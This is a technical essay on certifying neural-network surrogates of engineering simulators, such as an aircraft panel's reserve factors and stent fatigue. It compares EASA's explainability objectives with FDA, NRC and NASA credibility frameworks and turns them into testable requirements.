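At Level 1A, EASA asks for no special explanations for end users because it expects their work to stay much the same. That expectation is doubtful for a design surrogate. An engineer can check the stress map from a finite-element run for strange hot spots, but the panel network gives her only six numbers. Her work has changed even though her authority hasn't, so an applicant would benefit from using some of the objectives in the second group.

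### Who needs an explanation, and by what method

Objective EXP-01 requires the applicant to list the people, apart from end users, who will need explanations at some point in the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise. For the panel, the list would include the network's developers, the engineer who checks the work, the authority's structures specialist and the safety investigator. It would not include a court, because EASA considers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents and not to establish who was responsible. A manufacturer that also wants its records to help in a liability case has to add that need itself.

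Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of these people needs. EASA expects the explanations to serve at least three goals, which translate fairly directly to the panel:

- strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, for instance by showing that the reserve factor for shear failure depends on the shear load;
- detecting bias that remains after training, such as the wide errors at a few stringers;
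- confirming that there is no unintended behaviour, such as a reserve factor that rises as the load increases.

EXP-02 covers only what development and learning assurance require. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model will perform well on new data. An investigator who asks ten years later where the error in a particular value of 1.03 came from has to rely instead on EXP-09, the recording objective.

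EXP-03 requires the applicant to identify and document the explanation methods that meet these needs. A method can explain the whole model, a single output, or both. EASA's examples, which it calls illustrative, come from a project with Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based landing systems. Most of them are meant for images. They include pictures of what a network's filters respond to and maps of the pixels that influenced a result. Local approximation, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, is the example that transfers most easily to a table of 26 loads.

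This leaves the applicant with little guidance on choosing a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticizes the objectives in general because EASA does not specify which tools or processes to use.

More seriously, EXP-03 doesn't explicitly require evidence that the explanations are correct. An applicant could name a popular attribution method, attach a chart that looks sensible to a stress engineer, and claim to have met the objective. The requirement to ensure an explanation's validity appears only in EXP-17, among the objectives for end users, and EASA offers no means of compliance for it. For a surrogate, "valid" could mean that the explanation matches the network or that it matches the simulator, so an applicant has to decide which to claim and test.

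### Confidence, monitoring and records

The other six objectives in the first group are more concrete, and none of them requires an account of which inputs mattered.

EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how confident it is in each output, using measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. For the panel, this could be a lower bound, so that the engineer sees "1.03, and probably no lower than 0.99". The bound is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it holds as often as it should. To be 95% confident that it holds at least 99% of the time, engineers would need to test it on 299 randomly chosen simulator runs that the network has never seen, without a single miss. They should repeat the test for each group of stringers, since good results across the fuselage could hide the few places where the errors vary most.

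EXP-05 requires monitoring whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the machine-learning part has to work. For a surrogate, this is the domain of use. EASA specifies both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Checking 26 ranges is easy, but a load case can pass every range check and still have a combination of high shear and low compression that no training run covered.

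The distribution of queries matters because an optimiser that minimises weight will favour designs whose reserve factors the network overstates, since they look strong enough at a lower weight. Later queries may therefore cluster where the network overstates reserve factors most. An error rate measured on evenly spread test points would then be too optimistic for the final design, and only a check on the whole batch of queries would reveal the shift.

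EXP-06 requires monitoring to check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits. A program can easily reject an impossible value, such as a negative reserve factor. But checking whether a reserve factor of 1.03 is accurate requires the simulator's answer, so for a design surrogate this objective amounts to rerunning a sample of cases in the simulator during the design work.

EXP-07 applies the same idea to the confidence values from EXP-04. If the lower bound on a prediction falls below an agreed level, the system flags the case. EXP-08 requires the system's recorded data to include the results of all three monitors.

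EXP-09 requires a means of recording and retrieving the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends the data to support monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, continuing safety assessment by the applicant, and accident investigation. Accident investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs from the records, and they need tools that turn the data into a readable form.

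EASA's examples for investigations are flight recorders and crash-resistant memory. These would not help with the panel, because the company used the network in a design office, perhaps decades before the accident. An investigator would instead need a record of the sizing run. If the company keeps the exact network, the software and the inputs, it doesn't need to store the several million outputs, because the network is frozen and an investigator can recalculate them.

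### What end users should receive

EXP-10 to EXP-19 matter for the panel if the tool reaches Level 1B or the applicant adopts them voluntarily. EXP-12 is the most useful because it gives a test for whether an explanation is relevant. The recipient must be able to use the explanation to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. An attribution chart passes that test only if the engineer can compare it with what the simulator or stress theory would give. EXP-18 requires users' training and instructions to include procedures for when a monitor raises a flag.

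EXP-13 is harder to defend. It lets the applicant adjust the amount of detail to the situation and to the user's expertise and trust in the system. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may want more. This makes sense in a cockpit, where a long explanation takes time. In a design office, it would give the least information to the engineers most likely to accept a wrong number. EASA does warn elsewhere in the paper against creating over-reliance, and an explanation that reports a malfunction should reduce trust. For a reserve factor near 1, it is safer to show everyone the same error bound.

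### The two objectives for surrogates

EASA's guidance adds two objectives for surrogate models. SU-01 requires the applicant to capture "the accuracy and fidelity of the reference model" to help verify the surrogate's own accuracy. SU-02 requires the applicant to "identify, document and mitigate" the additional uncertainty from using a surrogate.

SU-01 sets no numerical threshold. The applicant has to work out how far the surrogate's credibility falls short of the simulator's, and how to compensate for any shortfall.

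Suppose physical tests show that the simulator's reserve factors are within 0.04 of the true values, and held-out runs show that the network is within 0.04 of the simulator. In the worst case the errors add up to 0.08, so the true value could be 0.95 when the network predicts 1.03. Combining the errors as the square root of the sum of squares would give about 0.057, but this assumes they are independent. That is hard to justify, since both models may be less accurate in the same places, such as where a panel switches from one buckling shape to another. The applicant could compensate by accepting only predictions of at least 1.08, which would make the structure somewhat heavier.

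For SU-02, EASA notes that strong discontinuities and non-linearities make it harder to build a good surrogate, and that calibration matters to the overall estimate of uncertainty. The applicant should also list gaps between the sampled points as a source of uncertainty.

Neither objective mentions explanation, and an applicant might argue that EXP-01 to EXP-09 do not apply to surrogates. EASA states that the objectives in the preceding sections on learning assurance "fully apply" to surrogates, but the explainability objectives come in a later section. EASA also states that the development explainability objectives apply to ready-made and retrained models, but it does not say this about surrogates.

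That argument shouldn't succeed, because EASA addresses its guidelines as a whole to any safety-related system that contains machine learning. LM-02, one of the learning assurance objectives that "fully apply", requires the applicant to set requirements for the model's "explainability capabilities". EASA also relies on EXP-02 and EXP-03 to strengthen the case that a model has no unintended functions.

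The learning assurance objectives add a great deal of testing. For example, EASA expects applicants to evaluate performance across all pairs of the parameters that define the domain, which is 325 pairs for 26 inputs. Testing pairs is far more practical than testing every combination of high and low values, but it can miss an error that appears only when three loads are high at once.

### The draft rules and the next concept paper

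EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft open for comment for three months. EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, partly to carry out Article 108 of the AI Act. The draft applies to data-driven AI, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). It keeps the basic structure of Issue 02. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes classifying systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements.

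The draft is a general framework for all of aviation. A second proposal, which EASA planned to issue in 2026, is supposed to connect it to the rules for each field, including aircraft certification. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but no second proposal. Until the second step is complete, an applicant cannot point to a certification rule that incorporates the new specifications.

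EASA is also revising the concept paper. On 3 June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. None of these additions concerns a frozen network trained on simulation results. It matters more for surrogates whether EASA keeps its promise in Issue 02 to link them to existing industry standards for qualifying software tools. The agency's announcement of Issue 03 does not mention tool qualification.

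EASA's September paper also describes Level 0, for AI that processes information with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making. A network that runs in the background of a sizing program has no direct user interaction, but it is not Level 0 because its output determines the skin thickness, which links it to decision-making.

Both drafts are open to revision, so an applicant who writes requirements from Issue 02 should record each objective's wording as well as its number. The project team can then trace a requirement to the final specifications even if EASA renumbers or merges the objectives.

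### The FAA and the industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use, favours starting with low-risk applications, and leaves much of the detail to industry standards. It sets out a plan and guiding principles but has no equivalent of the EXP objectives for an applicant to comply with.

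A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, is still preparing the main industry standard, which covers the process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. As of June 2026, publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. EASA expects to draw partly on this work to complete its own means of compliance.

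ED-324 is about products, so it may not help much with a network used only in the design office. ELISA also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix is not specific to aviation, but its subject is closer to what the panel network does.

### A surrogate that only produces evidence

Issue 02 is ambiguous about this use. Its general scope statement applies the aircraft certification guidance to "systems or equipment", and a network on a company server is neither in the usual sense. But the passage on surrogates mentions structural applications and describes a surrogate whose output "defines the required results", as it does when an applicant submits predicted reserve factors. That passage is more specific, so it is the better guide to what EASA intended.

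EASA's September 2026 paper gives a clearer test for when AI tools that approved organisations use need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its task. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a workstream separate from the rulemaking and Issue 03, so the detailed rules for design surrogates may eventually come from that workstream.

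Rerunning one panel in ten would not verify the network's results "fully", and checking them with a second network trained on the same simulation runs would hardly verify them "independently". Even rerunning every panel in the final design can miss a weak one. Suppose the network screens 5,000 load cases for each panel, and engineers rerun only the 20 with the lowest predicted reserve factors. If the network predicts 1.40 for a case where the simulator would give 0.96, and that prediction is too high to be among the 20, engineers would not rerun that case. The results of all 20 reruns could match the network's predictions even though the panel was too weak. To claim full verification, the applicant would also have to check the screening, for example by rerunning a random sample of the rejected cases and adding a margin for what the sample could miss.

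Existing structural rules apply whether or not any of the AI texts do. Under paragraph 25.307 of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, an applicant may use structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the applicant must test the structure. The American rule has nearly the same wording.

Decades of experience with finite-element analysis can support the simulator's results, but that experience shows nothing about how a particular network behaves between its training points. An applicant who describes the network as just a faster way of obtaining finite-element results therefore still has to show separately that it reproduces those results throughout the domain of use.

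In a 2020 certification memorandum on modelling and simulation for the structures of large aeroplanes, EASA also asks applicants to verify and validate their models, deal with errors and uncertainties, justify any extrapolation beyond the tested cases, and document the work. The memorandum does not call for explanations of individual results. An applicant could therefore satisfy traditional simulation guidance without examining how the network works internally. EXP-02 and EXP-03 add the question of whether the network responds to the right loads.

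### Requirements for the panel network

The table turns the objectives into requirements that an engineer could test. It assumes that the applicant submits some of the network's reserve factors as evidence without recalculating them. The percentages and limits are examples; in a real project, the applicant would agree on the values with the authority. EXP-17 is formally for end users, but the table includes it because a certifier also needs to know whether an explanation is valid.

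| Objective | Requirement | Who needs it | Question it answers | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List every role that produces, checks, approves or investigates a reserve factor, with the expertise assumed | Certifier | Who has to be able to follow the evidence? | Someone who signs off the panel is not on the list |
| EXP-02 | When only the shear load changes, the network's reserve factor for shear failure moves in the same direction as the simulator's in 99% of test cases near 1 | Checker | Does the network respond to the right load? | Agreement falls below 99% overall or at any group of stringers |
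| EXP-03 | The chosen method distinguishes two trial networks, one built to depend on shear and the other on compression | Checker | Could this method reveal a wrong dependence? | Both networks produce much the same explanation |
| EXP-04 | Each reserve factor has a lower bound that holds for 99% of unseen simulator runs | Designer and certifier | How far below 1.03 could the simulator's answer be? | The bound fails more often than that at any group of stringers |
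| EXP-05 | The system flags load cases outside the ranges or far from any training run, and batches that drift towards sparse regions | Designer | Is this case inside the domain of use? | The system accepts an unsuitable case that testers planted |
| EXP-06 | Engineers rerun a random sample from every sizing run in the simulator, including rejected load cases | Checker | Is the network as accurate in use as it was in testing? | Unsafe errors exceed the agreed limit, and the sizing run continues |
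| EXP-07 | Every case with a lower bound below 1 goes to the simulator | Certifier | Which predictions need a second source? | One of these cases enters the certification file without a rerun |
| EXP-08 | The record of each run contains every flag from the three monitors | Investigator | Did the system give a warning at the time? | A flag from a trial run is missing from the record |
| EXP-09 | An engineer from outside the team can reproduce any submitted reserve factor from the records alone | Investigator | What did the network receive, and what did it return? | The engineer gets a different number or cannot run the network |
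| EXP-17 | If an explanation names one load as the most important, changing that load also has the largest effect in the simulator | Certifier | Is the explanation true of the simulator as well as the network? | Another load has a clearly larger effect in the simulator |
| SU-01 | For each of the six failure modes, report the simulator's error against physical tests beside the network's error against the simulator | Certifier | How far could 1.03 be from the real panel's value? | A failure mode has no test data, or the network's error is larger and the applicant has added no margin |
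| SU-02 | List each uncertainty that the network adds, such as gaps in sampling, jumps in the output and differences after retraining, with a mitigation for each | Certifier | What new uncertainty did the surrogate bring? | A large error appears from a source that is not on the list |

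## Using the credibility rules for simulation in nuclear, medical and space engineering

Engineers used simulations to help show that reactors, implants and spacecraft were safe long before anyone trained neural networks to imitate those simulations. Regulators in these fields asked how wrong a simulation's result could be, whether that error mattered for the decision, and how the applicant knew. They rarely asked why the program had returned a particular number.

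Engineers call this approach credibility assessment. It depends on the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering a specific question. The same model can be credible in one context of use and not in another.

### V&V 40 and the FDA's nine steps

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, its standard on the credibility of models for medical devices, in 2018. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard helps engineers decide how rigorous their checks need to be but does not give step-by-step instructions for them.

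The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will compare a model with well-controlled bench tests. The FDA also provides for comparisons with animals, patients and whole populations. The FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title goes through nine steps:

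1. State the question of interest, which must be about the device or the patient, not the model.
2. Describe the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Choose which kinds of evidence to collect.
5. Set a goal for each aspect of that evidence, in proportion to the risk.
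6. Justify in advance why the planned evidence would be enough.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the results are good enough for the context of use.
9. Write a self-contained report on the model's credibility.

The FDA recommends sending it the plan after step 6 through a Q-Submission, its procedure for early feedback. If the agency wants more simulator runs or bench tests for a surrogate, they are easier to add at this stage than later.

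### One stent, two contexts of use

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. The artery squeezes it with every heartbeat, about 380 million times in ten years at 72 beats a minute. Metal that survives one squeeze can crack after millions. The fatigue safety factor is the repeated stress the metal can survive divided by the repeated stress it receives. Like the panel's reserve factor, it has to stay above 1.

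Suppose a manufacturer makes 40 sizes of stent and wants to check each one in 500 artery shapes. That would require 20,000 finite-element simulations, which at six hours each would take nearly 14 years on one computer. The manufacturer runs 2,000 of them, trains a network on the results, and uses the network to predict the safety factor for the other 18,000.

A suitable question of interest for this stent is the FDA's example of whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading. Asking whether the device is safe would be too broad, and asking whether the network is accurate would be a question about the model rather than the device.

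The manufacturer could use the network as a screening tool or as the main evidence. For screening, the network picks out the 200 cases with the lowest predicted safety factors, and engineers rerun those cases in the simulator and bench-test the weakest sizes. If the network is the main evidence, its predictions go straight into the submission, and the manufacturer bench-tests only one existing size.

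The decision consequence is high in both uses because a fractured stent can seriously injure or kill a patient. The FDA stresses that this rating depends only on what happens if someone answers the question of interest wrongly, not on the model.

Model influence is high when the network supplies the main evidence. It is low when engineers use the network for screening and base the decision on the simulator and bench tests, provided that they also rerun a random sample of the rejected cases, as they should for the panel.

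The manufacturer can combine the two ratings by following two examples in the FDA's draft guidance on AI for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), whose first three steps come from V&V 40. In one, an AI system's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks the fill level of drug vials, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. The consequence is still high but the influence is low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium. By the same reasoning, the stent network has high model risk as the main evidence and medium risk as a screening tool.

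These ratings determine how much evidence of accuracy the manufacturer needs. They do not measure the network's quality, so a very accurate network can have high model risk.

### Goals for the stent network

V&V 40 divides credibility into factors and grades the possible work on each. For the number of physical samples, for example, the lowest grade is one sample, the middle is several, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. The applicant picks a grade to match the model risk. The standard's factors are for physics-based models, but the FDA lets applicants define their own. An applicant could define factors like these for the stent network.

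| What engineers check | Screening tool (medium risk) | Main evidence (high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator against real stents | Several samples of one size | A statistically relevant number of samples, from sizes across the range |
| The network against unseen simulator runs | The simulator's worst cases are among the 200 that the network selects | A lower bound on the safety factor holds for every size, especially near 1 |
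| Uncertainty | A rough estimate, used to decide how many cases to rerun | Errors from the network, the simulator and the inputs, all carried through to the safety factor |
| Cases outside the training range | Engineers send them to the simulator | The manufacturer excludes them, or adds training runs and repeats the tests |

The same error can be harmless when a network is used for screening but disqualifying when its predictions are the main evidence. A network that overstates every safety factor by 10% still ranks the cases perfectly, so it would be a good screening tool. But if it were used as the main evidence, it would predict a safety factor of 1.06 for a stent whose simulated value is 0.96.

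FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) lists the agency's eight categories of evidence in his slides for the webinar, and explanation is not among them. The categories are code verification, calibration, bench tests, tests in animals or patients, comparisons with populations, emergent behaviour, plausibility, and numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use.

Plausibility, the argument that a model's equations, assumptions and inputs make sense, comes closest. The manufacturer can cite the laws of elasticity to support the simulator. The network contains no such laws, but the manufacturer could show that its predictions respond to strut thickness and artery pressure as the simulator's do. According to Pathmanathan's slides, a submission should include either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour, and plausibility counts as such evidence.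 Plausibility alone would be weak evidence for a high-risk use, because two networks can respond equally sensibly to strut thickness and still have very different errors.

### A published example with bone plates

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to one finite-element model in two contexts of use. The model predicts how a titanium plate for broken ribs behaves in a standard bending test. In the first context, the model is the only evidence that extra screw holes don't weaken the plate. In the second, it supplements physical tests of plates that have new curved shapes.

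Park and Lee rated the decision consequence as medium in both contexts, since a failed plate could injure the patient or require another operation. They rated the model influence as high for the extra holes and medium for the curved shapes. The model therefore had to agree with bench tests to within 5% for the holes and 10% for the shapes.

The model met the stricter limit. Its predictions were about 2% too high for stiffness, 3% too high for the force at which the plate began to yield, and 5% too low for the force after 10 millimetres of bending. It then predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. Park and Lee did not test plates with extra holes, but acknowledge that such tests would add useful evidence.

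The physical evidence behind this came from only four plates of one shape under one test condition, because a fifth plate slipped. Of the 23 credibility factors, the two for the number and range of test conditions got the lowest possible grade, even though the model was the only evidence about the holes. V&V 40 allows this if the applicant can justify it. In the FDA's webinar, panel members said that some factors will fall below the overall goal and that the final judgement is somewhat subjective. The framework makes such choices visible, but a reviewer still has to decide whether four plates are enough.

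Park and Lee compared several friction coefficients with the bench results and chose 0.1 as the best match. With a coefficient of 0.05, the force at 10 millimetres would have been 9% too low, and with 0.3 it would have been 12% too high, so the agreement within 5% is partly a product of tuning. The FDA separates calibration, in which engineers adjust a model to fit data, from validation, which needs independent data. A surrogate team makes the same mistake if it trains ten networks, keeps the one that does best on the test runs, and reports that score as the test result.

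The other detail is the test for uncertainty. Park and Lee divide the model's error by an expanded uncertainty:

U = 1.73 × √(u_D² + u_input²)

Here u_D is the uncertainty of the experiment and u_input is the uncertainty from the model's inputs. If the ratio is below 1, the known uncertainties can account for the error. For the force at 10 millimetres, the error was 6.79 newtons and U was 3.02, so the ratio was 2.25 and the model failed this test.

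Now suppose that a surrogate replaces the finite-element model. It gives the same results on average, but its predictions scatter by 4 newtons. If the applicant adds that scatter to the formula as a third uncertainty, U rises to 7.55 and the ratio falls to 0.90, so the surrogate passes a test that the more precise finite-element model failed. An applicant who uses this ratio for a surrogate should therefore combine it with a fixed limit on the error, as Park and Lee do, and report the surrogate's scatter separately.

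Of the credibility factors in V&V 40, the one for sensitivities is most like an explanation. Park and Lee changed each input by 0.1% and recorded the effect. Changing the distance between a support roller and the nearest loading roller in the test rig altered the stiffness by about 0.25%, while the same change in the titanium's elastic modulus altered it by only 0.10%. They used the results to decide which inputs to include in the uncertainty analysis. Attributions for a surrogate could serve the same purpose if they also hold for the simulator.

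### The network falls between the FDA's texts

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. Pathmanathan's slides list standalone data-driven models as out of scope. In the webinar, the agency described a machine-learning model trained on the results of a physics-based model as a hybrid, of which only the first-principles part is in scope. The guidance therefore covers the stent simulator but not the network.

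When an audience member asked about such combinations, Pathmanathan recommended separating the two parts as far as possible, using the guidance for the physics and the FDA's other resources for the machine learning, and talking to the agency early. The advice is reasonable, but the applicant still has to work out how the errors of the two parts combine when a safety factor is close to 1, a question that EASA's surrogate objectives at least raise.

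There are reasons to treat the two parts differently. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported AdvaMed's comments on the guidance. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued that a mechanistic model backed by physical tests is "more robust than empirical testing alone", partly because the correlations in purely data-driven models do not show causation. A surrogate learns only correlations from a mechanistic model's results, which is how the panel network could come to respond to compression instead of shear.

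The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI covers machine-learning models that produce evidence, but mainly for drugs. It also covers combination products that include a drug, so a drug-coated stent could fall within its scope, but a bare metal stent would not. The FDA says its recommendations may be relevant to all medical products, which gives the maker of a bare metal stent a reason to follow them voluntarily.

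Much of the FDA's draft suits surrogates well. The agency asks for test data that developers kept out of training and tuning, confidence intervals on every performance figure, and an account of how the applicant estimated uncertainty. Where relevant, applicants should also describe the reference method that produced the test data and summarise how well it performs. For a surrogate, the reference method is the simulator. If a person reviews the model's output, the evaluation should measure how well the person and the model perform together.

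The FDA acknowledges that it may be hard to understand how AI models reach their conclusions, and says that this may "necessitate methodological transparency". Its example is a submission that details the methods and processes used to develop the model. The draft also calls for "an explanation of each model used", meaning a description of the inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters, with reasons for choosing that approach. An applicant could provide all of this without explaining why the model made any particular prediction.

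Under the draft, an applicant whose model isn't credible enough for its risk can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. The draft does not list adding an explanation as a remedy.

The framework was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior staff has made the pace of the FDA's AI plans uncertain. A search for the final version may need both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because the FDA (2026) now uses the second term in place of the first under an executive order.

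### Reactor accidents

Nobody can test a full-size reactor by breaking its main coolant pipe, so nuclear safety analysis relies on simulation more heavily than most fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges what it calls an evaluation model, which includes the computer programs and everything else needed to apply them to an accident, such as assumptions, choice of inputs and the procedure for handling the output. A surrogate that supplied any of the results would be part of the evaluation model.

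The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2005 Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes how to develop and assess an evaluation model, the set of computer programs and other information used to calculate how a reactor behaves in an accident. The applicant defines the accident and the quantities that matter, such as the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Experts then rank physical phenomena by how much they affect those quantities. The ranking determines which experiments the applicant needs and how accurately the programs must represent each phenomenon.

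Engineers do the bottom-up part of the assessment by checking individual equations, such as the one for heat flow from a hot tube to steam. They do the top-down part by comparing the whole calculation with experiments on scaled-down reactor systems. If a neural network replaces the whole calculation, the bottom-up check is no longer possible because there are no separate equations to examine. If it replaces only the heat-flow equation, engineers can still compare it with the experiments for that phenomenon. The guide also recommends more work for novel methods, and a neural surrogate would be novel in most applications.

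Traditional accident analysis used pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988, US rules have also allowed best-estimate-plus-uncertainty methods, in which the applicant calculates the most realistic result and shows that the true result has a high probability of staying within the limits. In a common version, engineers run the program 59 times with inputs drawn at random from their uncertainty ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The highest result is therefore an upper bound for at least 95% of possible results, with 95% confidence.

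A surrogate could replace those 59 runs with a million, which would nearly eliminate the sampling error but would not reduce the surrogate's own error. If it understates the highest temperatures by 20 degrees, running it more times will not correct that. The applicant has to measure that error against the original program and add an allowance for it. Since 59 runs of the original program are often practical anyway, a surrogate may be more useful for finding out which uncertain inputs matter most.

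In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. They sort AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. A tool that helps design a safety system falls in the category of low autonomy and serious consequences of failure. People have time to check its output before acting on it, but an error they miss could significantly affect safety, so the regulators call for a robust verification process.

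The regulators write that it is "not currently feasible to transparently interpret" how an AI system's output relates to its inputs, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give "any significant assurance" of safety. They recommend relying instead on the surrounding design, for example by using the simplest suitable technology and having conventional systems limit what the AI can output. They list explainability as one benefit of dividing an AI system into small modules with clear functions, which fits the bottom-up checks in Regulatory Guide 1.203.

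Both statements are too sweeping for design surrogates. Anyone can see how the output of a small polynomial surrogate depends on its inputs. Testing is also much more informative for a frozen network with a limited input range than for a system that keeps learning in a control room, because engineers can run the simulator to get the reference answer for any new case. The regulators' warning applies better to a network with dozens of inputs, where engineers can't run enough simulations to cover every combination.

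In a review published in October 2024, the NRC found its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient for AI, though clarification may help in some areas, according to its website. Interest in explanation is growing elsewhere in the field. An international network on innovation in nuclear plants made explainable AI the subject of its first working group, according to NRC slides from 2023.

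### NASA's standard and the Crater model

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, an equation fitted to impact tests on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The tests used pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times larger. Crater predicted severe damage, but they discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage.

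Crater was, in effect, a very simple surrogate for physical tests. The problem was that the engineers were using it far outside its domain of use, where nobody knew the size or direction of its errors. It did not lack explainability, since anyone could read its equation.

NASA first issued the standard in 2008 and has revised it since. Analysts use it to rate a simulation's credibility on factors such as verification, validation, input data quality and the model's history of use. They must also give decision-makers an estimate of uncertainty and warn them if anyone has used the model outside its limits. As in V&V 40, the need for scrutiny depends on how much the results influence a decision and how serious the consequences could be.

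One of NASA's factors, the robustness of the results, is how thoroughly analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to. Explaining a surrogate across its whole input range could supply part of that information. Analysts would still have to check the explanation against the simulator, because NASA is concerned with how the real system behaves.

### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | What triggers more scrutiny | Evidence | Role of explanation |
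|---|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 and the FDA's 2023 guidance | Strong influence on a decision with serious consequences | Code checks, numerical error, and comparison with bench, animal or patient data | No category of its own; sensitivity and plausibility come closest |
| The FDA's 2025 draft on AI | The same two factors | Descriptions of the model and data, independent tests, confidence intervals and uncertainty | "Methodological transparency" about how developers built the model |
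| NRC process for evaluation models | New methods and complex accidents | Ranked phenomena, and experiments on separate effects and whole systems | Experts justify which physics matters, and engineers check individual equations |
| Joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC | Serious failures and greater autonomy | Verified outputs, monitoring, and simpler systems that limit the AI | A benefit of modular design, not a requirement |
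| NASA-STD-7009 | Strong influence on a decision with serious consequences | Credibility ratings, uncertainty, and warnings about use outside the model's limits | Knowledge of which inputs affect the results |

### ASME's work on machine learning

ASME also has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning applied to mechanistic and process modelling. Its scope fits the stent network better than that of either FDA text. An applicant should check what the subcommittee has published before inventing credibility factors for a surrogate.

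A standard for surrogates would be most useful if it settled how to grade the comparison between a network and its simulator. V&V 40 grades the number of physical samples from one to "statistically relevant". Simulator runs are cheaper than physical samples, and a team can easily produce thousands that all fall in the same safe region. A useful grade would therefore depend on where the runs fall, especially how many have a safety factor near 1, and on whether the team also used them to choose the network.

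## Deciding what testing must show and what explanation can add

An applicant who submits a surrogate's results makes several claims about the surrogate. For the panel network, the applicant might claim that it seldom overstates a reserve factor by more than 0.05 and that its predictions depend on the same loads as the simulator's. Engineers can check the claim about errors by running the simulator on new cases. The claim about loads seems to call for an explanation of the network, and experts disagree about how much weight a certifier should give such an explanation.

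Several research teams, some working with Airbus or for EASA, have tried to show how an aircraft surrogate could be certified. They relied almost entirely on tests, and in one project the tests missed a serious fault.

### The Airbus pipeline for reserve factors

Lacasa and colleagues validate their panel network in ten steps:

1. Assemble the simulation data and choose the inputs.
2. Check that the test points are neither too close to the training points nor too far from them.
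3. Choose a type of network and train it.
4. Measure the overall error on the test set.
5. Study how the individual errors are spread, including the rare large ones.
6. Look for inputs, such as particular stringers, where the errors are larger.
7. Look for output values where the errors are larger.
8. Use an explanation method to find out which inputs the network relies on.
9. Improve the data or the network where earlier steps revealed a weakness.
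10. Attach an uncertainty interval to each prediction and check the intervals on unseen data.

Engineers return to earlier steps when they find a problem, for example to add training data at a stringer with large errors.

Most of the results come from steps 4 to 7. Very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts, so a safety margin calculated from that distribution would have been too small. The errors also spread more widely at high reserve factors than at low ones, which is better than the reverse because a panel with a high reserve factor has strength to spare.

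Explanation appears only in step 8, as permutation feature importance. This method shuffles the values of one input, such as the shear load, among the test cases, so that each panel gets another panel's shear load. It then measures how much the network's average squared error grows. A large increase means that the network relied on that input. In an example with 22 inputs, three were clearly more important than the rest.

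An expert engineer should be able to justify the top inputs in this ranking, while those at the bottom are candidates for removal. The ranking also helps engineers decide where to look for errors in step 6, since nobody can study every combination of 26 inputs.

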